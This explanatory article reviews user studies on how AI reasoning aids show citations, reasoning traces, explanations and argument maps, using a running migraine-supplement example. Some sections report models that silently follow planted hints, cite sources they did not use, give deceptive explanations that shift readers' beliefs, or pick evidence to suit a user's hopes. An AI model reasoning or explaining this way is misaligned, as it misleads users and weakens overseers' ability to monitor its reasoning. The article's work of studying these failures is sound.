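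### Sources that the aid did not use

Sometimes a source supports the claim, but the aid got the claim from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites one of its documents that states this. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful, even though the reader sees the same answer and link.

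Khan and Bhuyan tested for such behaviour by planting words in the passages. They first had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from one of those sentences, pasted them at the end of a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. The original source was still there, so a model that cites the passage it relied on should still cite it.

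In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave essentially the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved its citation to the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% on a fourth set that used other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model did no better. Their training rewarded correct final answers, regardless of whether the agent cited the passage it used. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more.

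Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not examine the cases by hand to see how often this happened. Larger models may also behave differently.

The origin of an answer matters more when sources disagree. Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany can confirm it from the document, however the model came to cite it. But if the aid had settled on "yes" before it looked at any trials, and then searched for trials to cite, it would probably have left out the eight that found no benefit, and each of its four citations would still support the sentence beside it.

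### What readers do with citations

Citations can expose mistakes only if people look at them. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer or random links taken from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more. Even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones, so part of the effect came from the mere presence of a link. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. A designer who measured only trust could raise the score by adding links unrelated to the answer.

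Participants rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over one in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and doing so only displayed the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI search in which participants also rarely clicked on sources. People in these experiments had little at stake, and someone deciding whether to take a medicine might be more careful.

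Participants in Ding and colleagues' study who checked citations reported lower trust. Checking may have lowered it, since an irrelevant citation is a good reason to doubt an answer. But participants chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to do so. Average trust was 7.55 when people had checked random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference.

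Trust is a poor measure of whether citations help, because the right amount of trust depends on whether the answer is correct. Kim and colleagues therefore tested how 308 people used both right and wrong answers to difficult factual questions. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

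Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw these explanations. Readers could notice the contradiction without opening a source. An aid that removed such contradictions without correcting the answer would remove a useful warning.

The two experiments are compatible. In both, links made people more confident, but Kim and colleagues used links that real AI systems had supplied for the question, which could help a reader spot a wrong answer in a way that random links can't. Since so few people check, it also seems sensible to put the supporting passage next to the claim, and the results of Irons and colleagues suggest the same.

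### A perfect score for the migraine answer

Each of the four links in the migraine answer leads to a report that supports the sentence beside it, so citation precision is 1. The reader can be confident that the trials exist and that each found a benefit.

Recall depends on how the grader treats the opening sentence, "Yes, the supplement reduces migraines", which has no link of its own. Under the rule Onweller and colleagues used, the link to Trial A would cover it too. A lenient grader might accept that, and recall would also be 1. A stricter grader would object that one trial can't establish a general conclusion. Recall would then be 0.8, because the links support only four of the answer's five factual claims.

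The aid could probably pass the stricter grader's check by attaching all four links to the opening sentence, because the grader reads only the cited trials, and all of those found a benefit. Removing passages wouldn't reveal the eight missing trials either, since taking out any one of the four cited trials would leave three that still support "yes".

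## Showing the reasoning steps

A citation backs a single claim, but a reader may also want to know how the aid got from its sources to its conclusion. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some aids show the trace in full, some shorten it, and others turn it into a diagram or a program. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a mistake in them is still a good reason to look at the answer again.

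### Five ways to show a step

Suppose the migraine aid makes an arithmetic slip. To get the 25% reduction in Trial A, it should divide the difference of 2 migraine days by the placebo group's 8. Instead it divides by the supplement group's 6 and reports 33%. The same slip looks different in each form:

| Form | How the step appears | What the reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "So 2 fewer days. 2 out of 6 is 33%. Or out of 8? No, 33%", among hundreds of other sentences | Any step, once the reader has found it and the steps it depends on |
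| Summary | "Compared the two groups and calculated the reduction" | Very little, because the division is missing |
| Structured derivation | "Step 3, from steps 1 and 2: 2 ÷ 6 = 33%" | Whether the step follows from the ones it names |
| Program | `reduction = (placebo - supplement) / supplement`, with the current values alongside | The formula, and each value after each line |
| Graph | Arrows from "2 fewer days" and "6 days on supplement" to "33%" | Whether each result uses the right inputs |

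In every form except the summary, the reader can check one step against the steps it depends on without redoing the whole problem. In a full trace, those steps can be hard to identify. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users. Several struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a model branched off or corrected itself.

Full traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people read explanations of answers about events that overlap in time and rated how easily they could follow each step on a five-point scale. Full traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46, summaries of those traces 4.54, and short derivations that an algorithm built from the relevant facts 4.84. Yet the full traces were the best training material for three of the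 four smaller models tested, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to make traces readable. The ratings measure only how easy the explanations were to follow, since nobody in the study had to find a mistake. A summary may be easy to follow partly because it leaves out the steps where mistakes occur.

### Finding a planted error

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout helps people find mistakes. They randomly assigned 125 American undergraduates to one of four formats and gave each student ten worked solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step. One format was plain text. The other three were interactive, with the problem and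 its key figures beside the solution, a different colour for each variable, and buttons for moving through the steps.

| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, so that column is weak evidence that students could tell right from wrong. The second column is more convincing, because a guess is unlikely to identify the faulty step in a solution with four to seven steps. All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text in both columns. They did not differ significantly from one another in the first column, so the features they share may matter more than the choice between text, program and graph.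 No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports an identical test statistic for all three overall comparisons, which looks like a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons deserve more weight.

Adding structure to the reasoning seems to help less. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same problems in six static formats, with errors planted in some of the traces. In plain step-by-step traces, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound traces. When the model stated a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces. When it split the problem into smaller questions, they located 90.5% and raised false alarms on 20.8%.

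People's preferences did not match these results well. The format with a plan was the overall favourite, with 26% of votes. People most often chose the smaller-questions format as the best for locating errors, though it produced the most false alarms. This may be because headings and plans show how the reasoning is organised without showing which steps matter. Readers of plans noticed changes of direction slightly more often than readers of plain steps, but agreed slightly less about which step was most important.

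These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged each format for errors only once, so each format had at most 50 judgements, split between faulty and sound traces. The differences in false alarms may reflect the answers of only a few people. Some comparisons are also uneven because the factual questions had planted errors in only two of the six formats. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain steps and plans, since neither format had planted errors in those questions.

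Plain text came last in one study and did best in the other because the studies compared it with different alternatives. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning steps the same and made them easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues had the model write its reasoning differently for each format.

### Diagnosing a long trace

School maths solutions have only a few steps, but a reasoning trace from a current model can have more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag for these long traces. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to pick out the checkable ones and identify the earlier steps each relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For inferences, it translates the step and its premises into formal logic and uses a solver to test whether the step follows from the premises.

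In one example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is correct given that year, but the answer is wrong. ReasonDiag colours faulty steps red and outlines later steps that depend on them in red, so a reader can trace a wrong answer back to the original error. One participant, a maths student, used the links between steps in a 97-step trace to find a subtraction in which the model failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it.

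On 13 reasoning traces that people had annotated by hand, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged contained errors. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 directly whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because checking a flagged step takes less time than searching the whole trace. This trade-off is reasonable if readers do check the flagged steps, but ReasonDiag still misses about one error in five, and readers may assume that an unflagged step has passed the check.

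The 16 people who tried the tool gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They didn't try the same task with plain text, so their ratings can't show that they found more errors with the tool. Some found the diagram hard to read where many links crossed.

Graphs can sometimes reveal an omission. In a trace about a baseball statistic, one participant noticed a cluster of steps with no path to the answer. The model had gathered facts about a player named Roy White but never made the comparison. If the migraine aid had read all twelve trials and used four, a graph might show the other eight unconnected to the answer, whereas a summary could easily leave them out. But a graph, like the contradiction transparency measure, can only reveal trials that the search found.

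### Deciding with the reasoning on screen

People usually read an aid's reasoning because they have a question of their own, not because someone asked them to look for errors. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems and an AI to help solve them. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI got five of them right.

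| What people saw | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Both kinds of trace raised trust, but neither helped people solve more problems or better tell which of their own answers were right. In every group, people were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

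The lower score with full traces is hard to interpret. Those traces came from a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5, and people had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models' writing may still have differed. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because both came from GPT-5.

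People's descriptions of how they used the AI may explain why the traces helped so little. Of those shown full traces, 35.3% said they mainly took the AI's answers, and only 20.8% said they worked out an answer first and compared it with the AI's reasoning. With summaries, the shares were 27.5% and 28.6%. People who reported monitoring and evaluating their own thinking more carefully tended to overestimate their scores more.

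Traces can also make people give too little weight to what they know themselves. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI could not see. This rating counted more towards the correct decision than either of the others. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

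Once people had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw a brief version and 81.7% if they saw a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy in every group, by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. Some of this small difference may come from a higher starting point, since reasoning had made people modestly more accurate on the first 20 candidates. But the extra rating also reduced agreement with the AI by less among people who saw reasoning, which is consistent with their trusting the AI too much.

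### Why the results seem to conflict

Some interfaces helped people find errors, while other displays of reasoning made people trust the AI more without making them more accurate. Several differences between the studies could explain these mixed results.

Fernandes and colleagues favour fluency as the explanation, meaning that smooth, coherent text makes people feel they have understood. In their data, people who found the interaction more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, and this interest and excitement statistically accounted for part of the effect of traces. But the researchers did not vary how appealing the traces were, so something else could have caused both the enjoyment and the overestimation. Ease of reading alone is also unlikely to be the cause, because full traces raised trust about as much as summaries did.

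Length does not explain the trust either. In the hiring study, people agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw all three lines of reasoning or only the first. Length might still lower accuracy by making errors harder to find. An opposing theory is that people rely on AI less when its explanations take effort to read. The full traces in the LSAT study didn't have that effect, but people reported no extra workload from them, so many may have skimmed.

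Whether the reader has to act on a step is a more promising explanation. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, people had to point to the faulty step, which is difficult without comparing steps. In the LSAT and hiring studies, people only had to make a final decision. This fits the pattern, but none of the four experiments compared people who had to mark a step with people who did not. Other actions did not prevent the problem. People in the hiring study committed to a decision before seeing the AI's, and the full-trace group in the LSAT study pressed a button to reveal the answer.

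It also matters whether readers could solve the problem alone. Undergraduates can do school maths, so they can tell when a step is wrong. The LSAT problems were much harder, and a reader who can't judge whether a step follows gains little from seeing it. But ability can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Gao and Liang designed the hiring task so that people with the extra rating could beat the AI, and they still moved towards its recommendations when they saw its reasoning.

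The AI's main weakness was a missing rating, which helps explain the hiring result. Its reasoning about education and experience could be sound at every step and still lead to the wrong decision. Local tests catch faulty steps but not missing facts, and a series of sound steps may make the conclusion look better supported than it is. Fernandes and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test part of this explanation by comparing problems whose answers people can confirm with one click against problems whose answers they can't.

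### What designers can take from this

The best-supported design keeps the facts of the problem beside the steps, gives each variable a consistent colour and lets readers move through the solution at their own pace. Zhou and colleagues tested these features together, so it isn't clear which matters most. Asking readers to mark the step they doubt takes little effort and seems worth trying, although the evidence for it is indirect. A diagram should link back to the original text, since automatic flags are often wrong.

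Nothing in these studies suggests that showing a trace will, by itself, help people judge when to trust an answer. In the LSAT study, a summary did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the extra trust it produced was unwarranted. Shortening the reasoning did not prevent overreliance in the hiring study. The format users like best could be one in which they miss more errors.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend getting people to set out their own reasoning before they see the AI's. The hiring study casts some doubt on this, because its participants decided first and still relied too much on the AI. Writing down reasons may work better than just choosing "hire" or "don't hire", but neither study tested that.

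Telling people what the AI didn't know was not enough either. Participants in the hiring study knew which rating the AI lacked and could see it themselves. A note under the migraine answer that the search may have missed some trials would give readers much less information, because it wouldn't include what those trials found.

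## Explanations that sound right but do not report how the answer was reached

Suppose the reader who asked about migraine also says that their sister is sure the supplement works. The aid answers "yes" and gives the four favourable trials as its reason. If the reader had instead said that their sister found it useless, the aid would have answered "no" and quoted some of the other eight trials. Both explanations are unfaithful because they leave out the remark about the sister, which decided the answer. A reader who saw only one of the two answers could not detect this.

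Reading an explanation closely can't reveal whether it reports how the model reached its answer, so researchers test this by experiment. They change part of the model's input, or something it wrote, and see what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who found that language models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* found the same in models that write out long reasoning before answering.

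Reasoning models may still explain their answers more faithfully. In a comparison described in *Lie to Me* (2026), QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. However, the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

The test can catch a model that hides a hint's influence, but a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is lower when a model leaves key factors out of its reasoning, even if the reasoning appears faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

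### Changing the steps

In another 2023 experiment, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them. If an answer depends on the steps, removing or corrupting them should often change it, while rewording them should not. The results suggested that traces may not be faithful, especially in larger models. But an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the planted mistake or restored the missing content in a later step.

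Du and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the trace as it is. They stop it after each step, have the model continue 50 times from that point, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is then

importance = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before it).

In one geometry problem, the model checks its work for errors twice, and the sentences that introduce the two checks look almost equally promising. The first check doesn't change the probability. The second finds a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

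Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard when Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved their main set of maths problems.

They also combined this measure with a planted hint. The model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. Most people thought the author was, but the hint favored the opposite verdict. The model gave the hinted answer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of its traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the hint was added, so in most of the hinted traces no single step made much difference to the verdict.

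If a step barely changes the probability of the right answer, it gets a low score. A low score is a good sign that the reasoning was there to justify a settled answer, but it isn't proof, because a necessary step can still score zero. If a model always works out a sum correctly, the probability of the right answer is close to 100% before and after every step, even though the model may need to write the steps down. A low score means that the model would probably have reached the same answer with whatever it wrote next, not that it could have answered without writing anything.

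### The steps that seem to matter

People reading a reasoning trace form their own idea of which steps led to which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) compared those ideas with measurements of which steps depended on which. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 primary-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they concluded that it depended on the removed sentence.

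Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a sentence in a model's reasoning trace and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model started to plan its approach instead of stating the distance. An obvious but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that restates the numbers.

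On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People got 37.8% of the DeepSeek-R1 questions right but only 20.9% of the Qwen3 questions, which is worse than guessing.

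However, the experiment tests whether the model could do without a sentence, which doesn't establish whether the model used it. The 60 metres also appears in the problem, so the model can still find the number after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. The researchers also looked only at how the later sentence changed. Since the models had solved every problem, many of these changes may have made no difference to the final answer. The experiment is strong evidence that readers can't predict how a trace would change, but weaker evidence about what the answer depended on.

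Du and colleagues asked a similar question with language models as the readers. Each model read a trace and rated how much each step mattered, and the researchers scored it on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Because the measurements of importance are noisy, even perfect ratings would have scored only about 0.6 out of 1. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the achievable maximum on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

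Training the judges on examples helped, but mainly with wrong answers. On the main set of problems, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the solution was wrong and only 0.065 to 0.10 when it was right. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which makes it easy to spot. The steps by which a model finds a correct solution seem much harder to recognise from the text. These results come from small Qwen3 models working mostly on maths, and results for larger models may differ.

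### Good explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also mislead people about whether the answer is true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

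Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Part of that difference may be because people who already lean towards the right answer have less to change when the AI agrees with them.

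The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that people who considered themselves well informed about a headline were more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations of false headlines raised belief less when the stated facts did not support the verdict. One explanation in the study says a headline about the American broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand is true because Newsmax has supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. A reader can see without looking anything up that neither fact shows the company plans to expand. But if an explanation's logic holds and one of its facts is false, the reader has to check the fact.

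The explanations came from GPT-3, a 2020 model, and the researchers kept only the better ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied a more ordinary case, in which ChatGPT was meant to give correct explanations. Eighty people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. They saw the claim alone or with ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation based on those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or a pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

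With the claim alone, people were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and explanations took only 1.0 minutes per claim compared with 2.5 for passages. On those figures explanations look clearly better. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and separating those claims from the rest changes the picture:

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
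|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages did not significantly reduce this harm. Showing arguments for both sides did reduce it, but also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Replacing one explanation with two raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, the change improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. A designer might therefore reserve two-sided explanations for questions on which the aid is known to be unreliable.

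### When unfaithfulness does harm

Readers may not need faithful explanations. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose that people can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without knowing how the model came up with the claim or the argument. They call this "verifiability without transparency". For example, if an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser can compare it with the records of speakers and rooms. If a speaker is due in two rooms at once, the schedule has a conflict, however the AI produced it.

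Mathematics gives the clearest support for this view. If Lean accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether the model found it by careful reasoning or copied it from a hint. Similarly, in the problem about James's sprints, a reader can confirm that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentence in the trace prompted which. People would probably do badly at predicting how the trace would change, but they can check the calculation because they only need to know whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

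In the headline experiment, according to the preprint, GPT-3 wrote every explanation by completing the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The verdict was therefore fixed before GPT-3 wrote the explanation, and neither the honest nor the deceptive explanations reported how anyone had reached it. The honest ones were still useful because they were true, and a fact-checker could have confirmed that without knowing anything about GPT-3.

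Readers may be unable or unwilling to check an argument even when it is checkable in principle. People in the fact-checking study spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, they commonly said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and would trust ChatGPT. Such readers are relying on the AI's word rather than assessing its argument, so it matters to them whether the AI had good grounds for its answer.

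Some conclusions also can't be confirmed from the stated reasons alone. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to statements that are definitely true or false, which excludes matters of taste. An aid might say it recommended a novel for its prose when it actually chose the book because the user had mentioned the author. The user has no separate way to check that the recommendation is sound. The same problem arises when an aid weighs evidence. It might say it preferred one job candidate because experience matters more than education, when it would have said the opposite if the other candidate had been a man. Both candidates' records are accurate, and either ranking is defensible. The harm comes from the real reason, which only a faithful explanation would reveal.

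Selecting evidence matters most to users of reasoning aids. A useful test is whether the aid could have argued equally well for the opposite answer. It could not do this for a theorem, because there is no valid proof that a theorem is false. To argue for the wrong answer about a disputed fact, it often has to invent something. In the fact-checking study, ChatGPT defended a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by asserting that he did. A reader could have looked up that he ranked fifth. But when there is real evidence on both sides, an aid can argue for either answer without saying anything false. The argument then shows only that some evidence exists, and the reader needs to know why the aid chose it.

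Questioning the aid may not be enough to check its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which one person argued for an answer, sometimes a wrong one, while a judge asked questions. Many of the judges' mistakes happened because the person arguing had obscured the relevant evidence.

Faithfulness also has some value when the argument can be checked. Suppose an aid tends to follow its user's hints and then look for a proof. When the hint is right, the proof will be as good as any other. But a user who thinks the aid reached the answer independently will trust it too much on the next question, where the hint may be wrong and no proof is available.

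### What the reader of the migraine answer needs to know

Readers can check the migraine answer's claims about each trial against the trial's report, so faithfulness doesn't matter for those claims. But the conclusion depends on which trials the aid selected. From the same twelve trials, it could have answered "no" and accurately cited the eight that found no benefit. The four favourable trials therefore can't by themselves explain why the aid answered "yes", and the explanation leaves out what led the aid to choose them.

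The reader could try a version of the hint test by asking the question in two new conversations, mentioning in one that the supplement worked for a friend and in the other that it didn't. If the answer changes to match the remark, the trials did not determine it. If the answer stays at "yes", the reader has ruled out only the remark's influence. A search that favours positive papers could still be the cause, because it would return the same four trials both times.

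A faithful explanation would help if it covered how the AI chose which trials to include. If the AI reported that it had found twelve trials and left out eight because the reader seemed to hope for good news, the reader would know what was wrong. But the explanation couldn't reveal trials that the search had missed, and neither could a graph of the reasoning.

The aid could instead state a rule for including trials, such as every randomised trial with at least 50 patients, and list all twelve with their sizes. The reader could then apply the rule to each trial and check whether the answer followed it. The aid's actual reasons for its selection would matter less, although it might still have chosen the rule because the rule favoured "yes".

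## Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. The links record the reasoning that connects the claims, which a list of atomic claims leaves out. Whoever draws the map must also decide what role each claim plays in the argument.

### The parts of a map

An argument map puts each claim in its own box, with the main conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections underneath, which can have reasons and objections of their own. A reason often needs more than one claim. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) uses the textbook argument that Socrates is mortal. "Socrates is human" and "All humans are mortal" are premises of a single reason, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Drawing them as two reasons would imply that if one failed, the other would still support the conclusion. Splitting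 a single reason in this way was the most common mistake among the first-year students Twardy taught at the University of Melbourne.

An objection can target a claim or an inference. A reader who doubts that Trial B found a benefit, perhaps because many patients dropped out, is objecting to a claim. A reader who accepts all four results but denies that they show the supplement works is objecting to the inference.

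Objections to an inference are easier to handle once the map includes the premises that the argument leaves unstated. In the software that Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, used with their students, these premises have a dashed border. The migraine answer has at least one:

- The supplement reduces migraines.
  - *because*
    - Trials A, B, C and D each found a benefit, and
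    - those four trials fairly represent all the trials (unstated).

The reader who objected to the inference now has a box to object to.

Twardy's students used two simple rules, devised by Neil Thomason, to find unstated premises. Every meaningful term in the conclusion has to appear in each reason, and every meaningful term in a premise has to appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason. In the migraine answer, the stated premise mentions the trials but the conclusion doesn't, so the second rule shows that a premise about the trials is missing. It doesn't show what that premise is, and "Whatever these four trials find is true" would satisfy the rule. The rules only match words, so they also accept the argument that a crust of bread is better than a steak, because nothing is better than a steak and a crust of bread is better than nothing.

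### Which arguments survive attack

When a map contains objections to objections, it may not be obvious which arguments to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a way to decide using only the attacks between arguments, regardless of what the arguments are about.

An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set of arguments, or defended by it, if members of the set attack everything that attacks the argument. The set is *admissible* if none of its members attack each other and it defends them all. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The *grounded extension* is a more cautious choice. On a finite map, it can be found by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding any that those defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

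Consider three arguments about the supplement:

- P: Four trials found a benefit, so the supplement works.
- Q: Eight other trials found none, so the four prove little. (Attacks P.)
- R: Those eight trials used too small a dose to count. (Attacks Q.)

If the map contains only P, P survives. With P and Q, only Q survives. With all three, P and R survive, since R defends P against Q. In these cases the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension, but the two can differ. Dung's example has two arguments that attack each other: Nixon is a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and Nixon is a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Each argument by itself forms a preferred extension, while the grounded extension is empty because a cautious reasoner accepts neither.

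In Dung's account, an argument with no attacker on the map is always accepted, even if a good objection exists and nobody has added it.

### Scoring support and attack

Evidence usually comes in degrees, so many systems give each argument a score between 0 and 1. A widely used rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016 and which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) still uses in its main experiments. Every argument starts with a base score. The rule first combines the scores of an argument's supporters, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into one number:

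*S* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ).

It combines the attackers into *A* in the same way. With no supporters, *S* is 0, and with no attackers, *A* is 0. An argument with base score *b* then gets the final score

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least *A*, and

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger.

Suppose the conclusion that the supplement reduces migraines starts at a neutral 0.5, and each trial has the same score, 0.5, because the trials are of similar size and quality. The four favourable trials give *S* = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375. Nothing attacks the conclusion, so its final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9375, or about 0.97.

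Adding the other eight trials as attackers gives *A* = 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996, which is about 0.059 larger than *S*. The final score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.059, or about 0.47. A system that treats any score above 0.5 as true would narrowly switch from "yes" to "no".

The narrow margin comes from the rule more than from the trials. Neither *S* nor *A* can exceed 1, and four trials already bring *S* close to that limit, so twice as many trials on the other side add little. If every trial had a score of 0.8, the result would be 0.499, so stronger trials would make the verdict less decisive. Two other rules give these results for the same map:

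| Rule | Four trials | All twelve trials |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| QuAD | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.90 | 0.10 |

QuAD, an older rule that *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses, averages one score calculated from the supporters and another calculated from the attackers. The quadratic energy rule, which *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes alongside DF-QuAD, subtracts the attackers' total from the supporters' total, which here gives 2 − 4 = −2. Squaring the difference and dividing by one more than the square gives 4/5, so the score moves four fifths of the way from 0.5 to 0. The same evidence can therefore look evenly balanced or strongly negative depending on a formula that few readers will see. None of these scores is the probability that the supplement works.

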